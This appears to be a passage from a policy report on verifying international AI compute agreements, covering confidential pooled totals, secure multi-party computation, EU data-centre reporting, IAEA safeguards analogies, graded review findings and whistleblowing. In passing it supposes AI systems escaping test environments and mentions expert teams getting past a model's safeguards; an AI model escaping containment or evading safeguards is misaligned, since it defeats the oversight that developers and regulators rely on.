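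Even the number of contributors can be a secret. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, which Linehan and Dineen wrote for Ireland's statistics office, gives the hypothetical example of two uranium companies that do not know about each other. Each would learn that it has a competitor from a table that lists two companies. Similarly, a total for "six states" would reveal a secret programme if only five states were publicly known to have one.

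Weak protection can also make the data worse. SDCTools warns that a company may refuse to answer, or send a false figure, if it thinks rivals could work out the true one.

### Five states and one total

Suppose five states declare the training compute they used in a year as 5.0, 2.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 (all × 10²⁶ operations), and the review body publishes only the total of 7.5. State A, which declared 2.0, subtracts its own figure and learns that the other four used 5.5 between them. The largest state therefore used at most 5.5, which is 10% above the 5.0 it declared.

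State A can probably do better, because it will have some idea of what the three small states are doing. If it can estimate their combined 0.5 to within 20%, its error will be at most 0.1, and it will know the largest figure to within 2%. If State A had also published its own 2.0, anyone could do the same calculation.

This total would meet a minimum of five contributors. It would also meet a 75% limit on the largest contributor's share, which is 67%, but would exceed a 90% limit on the combined share of the largest two, which is 93%. The small states' combined 0.5 is exactly 10% of the largest contributor's 5.0, so under the p% rule an office that used 10% could publish the total, but one that used 15% could not.

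Statistical offices keep the value of p secret because contributors who know it can work out more about each other's figures. In the example, if State A knew that the body used 10% and had published the total, it could infer that 5.5 − x₁ is at least 0.1 × x₁. The largest figure, x₁, is then at most 5.0, which is its actual value. States that negotiated the rules of an AI agreement would know p because they had agreed on it.

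Publishing a total before every state has reported can also reveal an individual figure. If the body published 2.5 for the four states that filed on time and later corrected the total to 7.5, everyone could work out that the fifth state's figure was 5. The body should wait for all five reports. In an agreement between only the United States and China, no timetable would help, because each government could subtract its own figure from any exact total to get the other's.

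### What it costs to hide the largest figure

| What the body publishes | State A's upper limit for the largest figure (really 5.0) | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total of 7.5 | 5.5 | Each state's share |
| "Between 5 and 10" | 8.0 | Any change within the range, even a near doubling |
| Total of 22.5 for three similar years | 16.5, or 5.5 a year on average | The year in which anything happened |
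| Total of 8.5, after ten more states with 0.1 each join | 6.5 | A clear picture of the few states that matter most |

A wide range protects the largest state best in this example, but the total could rise from 5.1 to 9.9 without changing the published result.

If every state does the same amount each year, publishing totals over a longer period does not make State A's estimate less accurate. It is still 10% too high. The longer period does hide sudden changes. If the largest state went from 2.0 to 5.0 to 8.0, its three-year sum would be the same as if it had stayed at 5.0, and other governments would miss the growth they most wanted to know about. The periods also must not overlap, because anyone could subtract one three-year total from the next and see how the newest year differs from the one that dropped out.

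Adding ten small states to the total raises the error in State A's estimate to 30%, unless State A can guess their figures too. The body could instead publish a combined figure for the computing used to train models and to serve customers. That would hide the training figure much better, but readers might then mistake the extra computing used by a popular new chatbot for a race to build bigger models.

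A secret also loses value while publication is delayed. A total published two years late would still be useful to historians and electricity planners, but it could not be used to warn anyone about a dangerous model in time.

The easiest solution is to ask for consent. British law lets an office publish a company's figure if the company agrees in writing. If the largest state let the body publish its 5.0, the most sensitive remaining figure would be State A's 2.0. Most readers could work out only that State A's figure was at most 2.5, which is 25% above the true value. The largest state might well agree if it is proud of its lead.

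### Adding figures that nobody sees

So far, the review body has had to see all five figures to add them up. Cryptography can be used to calculate the total without anyone seeing the individual figures. One method, a form of secure multi-party computation, works as follows. To keep the numbers simple, the states count in units of 10²⁵ operations, so their figures are 50, 20, 2, 2 and 1. They also keep only the last three digits of every sum.

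1. Each state splits its figure into five random-looking pieces. State A might split 20 into 611, 87, 940, 305 and 77, which add up to 2,020, or 020 once it drops the first digit.
2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other states.
3. Each state adds up the five pieces it now holds and publishes the last three digits.
4. Anyone can add the five published numbers. The last three digits are 075, the correct total.

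A state that receives 940 from State A learns nothing about State A's figure, because the other four pieces could bring the sum to any number. If the other four states pooled their pieces, they could work out State A's 20, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own figures from the total. Other methods encrypt the figures so that a computer can add them without decrypting them.

The encryption does not protect against subtraction, because State A sees the same 7.5 and can make the same estimate. The program could apply the p% rule before releasing the total, but refusing to release it would suggest that one state was far ahead.

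The method also does not verify that the inputs are true. If the largest state enters 3.0 when its true figure is 5.0, the program will correctly calculate a total of 5.5 from the false input. Cryptographers can add a proof that every input lies below an agreed limit, but a false number below that limit would still pass.

Reviewers could close part of this gap by checking each state's figure first. The state would then file a code computed from the checked figure and a long random number, which would keep anyone from finding the figure by trying every possibility. The program would accept only inputs that matched the codes. This would prevent a state from showing reviewers 5.0 and entering 3.0, although the reviewers might still have missed a false 5.0. The method would be most useful where each state trusted a different team and no single body could see all the figures.

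### Pooled figures in practice

The Paris rules allow a country to merge categories in its climate inventory. Under the UNFCCC guidelines, the country then writes IE, for "included elsewhere", in the empty line to show that the emissions are counted under another heading. Merging leaves the national total unchanged, so it does little harm if the country's pledge is about that total.

The IAEA publishes the total amount of nuclear material under its inspection for broad groups of states. These totals show how much material the agency has to monitor, but they do not replace its checks of each country, which use detailed confidential accounts.

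The European Union's database on data centres is closer to AI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The Commission sees every report, each country sees those from its own territory, and the public sees totals for each country and for the whole EU. Averages by type or size of centre are published only if the group has at least three centres. Three centres owned by the same company would meet this minimum, because the rule counts centres rather than owners.

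*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the clause that keeps individual centres' figures confidential, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Several legal scholars think the clause violates the public's right to environmental information.

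People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Even with individual figures kept secret, only 36% of eligible centres had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of their data reliable. If the centres were of similar size, the totals would rest on reliable data for about 29% of what the law was meant to cover. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality damaged the second round of reporting. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed continuing problems with quality.

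The EU now plans to publish ranges for individual data centres too. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, sorts centres into seven energy classes, from A to G, so a label shows roughly how efficient a centre is without giving its exact figures. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the Commission has since approved the scheme, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council.

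At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Indian and international AI developers also agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The pledge is voluntary, and the findings are due by the next AI summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The findings should help governments see which industries are adopting AI, but will reveal little about how companies train or guard their models.

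### What a total can show

Totals are good for following trends. If the five states' total rose from 7.5 to 15 in a year, governments would know that training was growing fast and could plan for the electricity it would need. A pooled count of safety incidents could also give early warning. If developers together reported 10 escapes from test environments in one quarter and 40 in the next, regulators would have reason to ask all of them about the increase, even without knowing which had the most.

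A total across states cannot show whether one state kept its pledge. If each of the five had promised to stay below 4.0, the largest state would have broken its promise by using 5.0. The total of 7.5 would not reveal this, because figures of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 add up to the same amount without any breach. A total above 20 would prove that at least one state had broken the limit, but not which one. False figures can also cancel out in a total, as they nearly did when the Soviet Union over-reported its catches of legal whale species.

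A total within one state can be more informative. If State A had pledged to keep the combined figure for all its companies below 4.0, other states would need only that combined figure, 2.0, and no company would have to publish its share. A total would not show whether the state had kept a pledge that applied to each model, such as testing it before release. One untested model among 20 tested ones would go unnoticed unless the report gave the number of exceptions.

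Where a limit applies to each state, the body could publish a range for every state instead of a total, much like the EU's energy labels. If the ranges were "below 1.0", "1.0 to 4.0" and "above 4.0", readers would see that the largest state had broken its pledge but not by how much.

### When reviewers can vouch for the total

All these figures are still declarations. Reviewers can make the total much more believable by examining the evidence behind each figure, as long as they also check for runs that were counted twice or left out. If a company from State A does a run on chips rented in another country, both states might count it, or neither might. The reviewers need a list of the runs each state included, and the states need to use the same counting rule and cover the same dates. Reviewers should describe the result as a total of declared runs unless they have also looked for undeclared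 ones.

The states' uneven sizes make the total hard to protect but also easier to check, since reviewing just the two largest states would cover 93% of the compute. Reviewers should concentrate on the largest figure, because a 30% error in it would be 1.5, or three times what the three small states used together. But a small state could leave out its only run and barely change the total, so each state's pledge would still need its own review.

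The reviewers have to be careful even when they describe their work. If they announced that they had checked two states with 93% of the total, State A could multiply 7.5 by 0.93, subtract its own 2.0 and get almost exactly 5.0. "More than half of the total" would be safe, because State A could already work that out.

They should also publish any doubts about the individual figures behind the totals. Readers of the EU's totals know that a fifth of the data is unreliable only because the Commission could see the individual reports. An AI review body could similarly state, without naming the state concerned, that it had found no serious errors in four of the five declarations and could not confirm the other. Governments would then know how far to trust the trend, but they would need a separate finding about a particular state to learn whether it had kept its pledge.

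## Writing the published finding and dealing with doubts

The IAEA sums up its yearly findings on most countries in a standard sentence, and readers never see most of the evidence behind it. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The sentence is still useful because the agency has defined it and uses the same wording for every country in the same position. Reviewers of a national AI report would need fixed wording too.

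### Graded findings

A single "pass" for State A's whole report would hide large differences, because reviewers can check a test score much more thoroughly than the absence of a hidden training run. They should grade each claim separately:

1. Complete in form: the state filled in every required field and followed the counting rules, but the team did not check the figure.
2. Consistent with the evidence seen: the team examined records, and they agree with the claim.
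3. Independently reproduced: the team got a matching result from its own test or measurement.
4. Could not be assessed, followed by the reason.

They would also need the wording "contradicted by the evidence", to use only after the state has had a chance to explain.

A short explanation should go with each grade. "Consistent" could mean that the team read a log the company had picked, or that it compared the power supplier's records with logs from days the team chose itself. The second is much better evidence, and a reader can learn which it was without seeing either record. The findings on State A might read:

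| Entry | Grade | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One run of 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations | Consistent | "We chose 12 days and compared the chip logs with the power supplier's records. We did not repeat any training." |
| 2. No other run above 10²⁶ | Consistent at declared sites; not assessed elsewhere | "State A did not show us its records of chip imports." |
| 3. A score of 12% on the dangerous-capability test | Reproduced | "The declared version solved 28 of 200 randomly chosen tasks under the agreed conditions." |
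| 4. Safeguards that fail on fewer than 0.1% of requests | Reproduced for ordinary requests | "We saw 6 failures in 20,000 requests. One of two expert teams got past the safeguards, and the company has since repaired them." |

Giving the reason for a finding matters most when reviewers could not assess a claim. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, is a good model because it shows what inspectors knew, when they last knew it and what stopped them from learning more. The agency estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and says it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The agency says it cannot determine how much Iran has now, or where, because Iran has not provided information or access.

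If a published finding doesn't explain why checks are missing, readers might put Iran in the same group as Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) attributes the missing checks in Iran to its "persistent lack of cooperation" and the gaps in Ukraine to conditions outside that country's control.

The IAEA also draws no conclusion for countries that still have an outdated agreement meant for those with little nuclear material. The old text suspends the IAEA's right to inspect and the country's duty to file a first list of its material. In 2020 the agency's head asked 31 such countries to change their agreements, and by the end of 2024 only 15 still had the old text. Withholding the conclusion may have helped, although the agency also offered these countries assistance. Similarly, a state that files a tidy AI report but admits no reviewers should get no finding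 better than "complete in form".

### The nuclear agency's two conclusions

The IAEA can reach one of two conclusions about a country under its full inspection agreements. The narrower one is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which means that inspectors found no sign of diversion or of secret production at declared sites.

The second, called the broader conclusion, is that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To draw this conclusion, the agency must also find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The published wording is suitably cautious. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) uses the phrase "found no indication of the diversion".

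The broader conclusion grew out of a failure. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, part of which it had hidden inside its declared one. The agency then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, and it draws the broader conclusion only for countries that have one in force. An AI agreement could ask for similar access:

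| Extra access under an Additional Protocol | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Every stage of the fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste | Every stage in the life of a chip, from import to scrapping |
| All buildings on a nuclear site, at short notice | All halls on a data-centre site, at short notice |
| Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material | AI research below the reporting threshold |
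| Makers and importers of sensitive equipment | Makers and importers of AI chips |
| Environmental samples from undeclared places | Power readings and visits at sites missing from the state's list |

This access does not guarantee the broader conclusion. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61, because it was still looking into possible undeclared activities. In 2025, it again drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries.

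Reviewers could give State A a good finding on its declared run years before they could say that they had found no sign of any undeclared run. The published report should put the two findings on separate lines, because a hurried reader could easily mistake the first for the second.

### How much a clean review should persuade

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 70% chance that State A has no undeclared run. Imagine 100 countries like State A, of which 70 are honest and 30 are hiding a run. A review that catches a hidden run 40% of the time exposes 12 of the 30 and misses 18. If it never accuses an honest country, 88 countries get a clean result, and 70 of those are honest. A clean result should therefore raise the government's estimate from 70% to 70/88, or about 80%.

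A review that catches hidden runs 90% of the time misses only 3 of the 30. A clean result then raises belief to 70/73, or about 96%. In general, if p is the belief beforehand and d is the chance of catching a hidden run, the belief after a clean review is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Belief before the review | After a clean review with d = 0 | With d = 40% | With d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 81% |
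| 70% | 70% | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

After the weaker review, a rival that started at 30% would still think State A was probably cheating. A team that looks only at the declared run has a d of zero, so its clean result should not change anyone's belief about undeclared runs.

Two clean reviews, each with a 40% chance of detecting a false report, would together raise a 70% belief that the report is accurate to about 87%, provided that the two teams used different evidence.

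Baker and colleagues expect verification to end in a probability, such as a 90% chance that a state complies. Any such figure depends partly on a prior view of the state's honesty, and governments will disagree about that. Reviewers would do better to publish d and let each government combine it with its own prior view.

They could estimate d with a trial in which a willing state hides ten mock training runs in its records. If the team found four, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 69%. A government that began at 70% should then end between 74% and 88%. More trials would narrow the range.

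False alarms hardly change what a clean result means, but they make a bad one much less reliable. If the weaker review also wrongly flagged 5% of the 70 honest countries, it would flag 3.5 of them on average, along with the 12 that were cheating. Almost a quarter of the flagged countries would be innocent, so reviewers need a way to follow up a doubt before anyone makes an accusation.

### When a doubt remains

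Suppose chip makers' records show that they delivered 215,000 H100s to State A's company, which declared 200,000. The other 15,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or they could be sitting in a warehouse. The written question and request for access suggested earlier could form part of a longer inquiry:

1. The team sends a written question and gives State A two weeks to answer.
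2. If the answer does not account for the chips, the team drafts a finding and gives State A a week to reply. The reply appears beside the finding, with any secrets removed.
3. A second team examines the evidence without knowing what the first concluded.
4. If both teams have doubts, they ask for further access, such as a visit to the warehouse or the records of any resale.
5. If the gap remains or State A refuses, the review body refers the matter to the member states, setting out the facts and any refusal without guessing at motives.

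Baker and colleagues suggest several tools for the middle of this process. A permanent commission of experts from the member states could clear up misunderstandings, as similar bodies have done in arms control. Reviewers could also sample the suspicious site more heavily. This takes the state time and money, so it gives honest states a reason to keep good records. In extreme cases, the review body could demand that a company switch off some of its chips during the inquiry, though that would be very expensive if the suspicion proved wrong. States might also impose partial penalties to deter many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish.

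Non-punitive rules could let the inquiry end unresolved after the second step. Under the Paris rules, the UNFCCC schedules a visit for a country's next report if the last review team recommended one, and lead reviewers give priority to issues from earlier reviews. Doubts therefore stay on record, but the next report may be two years away, and the country can give another poor answer then. An AI agreement should require reviewers to publish any question that is still open after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days.

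Referral can fail too. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025. A year later, four Western governments were introducing another resolution, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In September 2026, Russia and China used their UN Security Council vetoes to block the mandate of a panel of experts on Iran, according to Newsroom America's summary of a British statement. The United States and China both have Security Council vetoes, so either could block action on its own AI report. An AI agreement would need a separate body in which a state cannot vote on its own case.

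### Harsh findings and lost access

A state that expects a harsh finding may decide to keep reviewers out. Iran's recent history seems to support this. Its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA less than three weeks after the IAEA board's 2025 finding. In September Iran agreed on procedures for new inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna complained that Iran's violations had grown since the first finding.

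However, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the board's first vote, and the United States attacked nine days after that. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran had already stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the vote. The November cancellation looks more like a response to the board, but nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the findings from those of the attacks.

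Access has since depended on wider negotiations. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that the agency's head believed an interim peace accord required Iran to admit inspectors. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them.

Softer findings would also do less damage to a cheating state's reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats that damage as the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI agreement. A review that never publishes bad news also cannot reassure anyone, because its d is zero and a reader who was 70% sure that the state was complying would still be 70% sure after the review.

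Reviewers can avoid some of the harm by describing honest mistakes mildly and giving credit for repairs. A refusal should have worse consequences for a state than a wrong figure. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. That presumption would be unfair to a state with a real military secret unless the state could first offer other evidence. The states should write these rules into the agreement at the start, because a state already under suspicion is unlikely to accept them.

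### Whistleblowers and later corrections

Employees can compare a published finding with what they know. An engineer who worked on a second large run would recognise State A's entry 2 as false. Baker and colleagues write that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. If 200 people knew about a hidden run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If only 20 knew, it would be 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful if they all face the same threats.

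An anonymous website may not protect someone whose computer the government is watching. Baker and colleagues suggest having companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the review body has secured. If every visit lasts equally long, the company cannot tell who talked. Employees could check the parts of the national report that concern their own work and describe a breach, but could not hand over models, data or code. The review body could also reward whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does by paying them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The review body should pay only after confirming an allegation, to discourage false ones.

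A tip should reopen the review at the first step. To protect the source, the team could add the suspicious site to a batch of randomly chosen visits. Reviewers may also think the published wording misrepresents the evidence, so they should have the right to publish a short dissent that reveals no secrets.

News reports and company announcements can also raise doubts after a review. The IAEA collects such material in a database, which it updates twice a day and its analysts sort by country. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public version for AI, since they wouldn't need permission from any government or company.

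Old reports also need correcting when the rules change. Climate reporting rules require countries to recalculate earlier years so that a change in method does not look like a change in emissions. Suppose State A reported 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations for one year. A new rule then added the computing used to generate training text, and State A reported 2.6 × 10²⁶ for the next year. That looks like growth of 30%, but if the first year comes to 2.5 × 10²⁶ under the new rule, the real growth is 4%.

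The first version should stay online beside the correction, with the date and the reason for the change. The review body should then reconsider its own grade. If a state corrects a false figure that reviewers had called consistent, the body should count that as a miss and lower its estimate of d.

### Signs that a review system is failing

| Warning sign | Figures the review body could publish |
|---|---|
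| Findings never vary | Number of claims given each grade, by year |
| States claim confidentiality without reasons | Share of secret entries that came with a reason |
| Reviewers depend on those they review | Share of reviewers who take jobs with a reviewed company or government within two years |
| States talk their grades up | Grades raised after a state's comments, with and without new evidence |
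| Doubts drag on | Age of every open question |
| Others find the errors | Errors that employees, journalists or later governments exposed after a clean review |

If 10% of claims were false and reviewers caught 40% of those, each claim would have a 4% chance of producing a contradiction. The chance of finding none in 100 claims would be below 2%. A long run of perfect results therefore means that states are unusually honest or that reviewers are missing false claims, and the trial with mock runs would help to show which. The IAEA's findings do vary, from the broader conclusion to no conclusion.

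Another warning sign is an official who tells journalists more than the published findings contain. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complains that the IAEA's June report on Iran gives much less detail about the location of enriched uranium than the agency's head gave in earlier interviews. Other governments then cannot tell whether the extra detail is a finding or an opinion.

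Dependence may be hard to see in these figures, because a reviewer can go easy on a company to keep good access the next year. Each year, a separate panel with security clearance could regrade a random sample of finished reviews using the same secret evidence, and publish how often it disagreed. Its members should have no further reviews to do and no wish to work for the companies.
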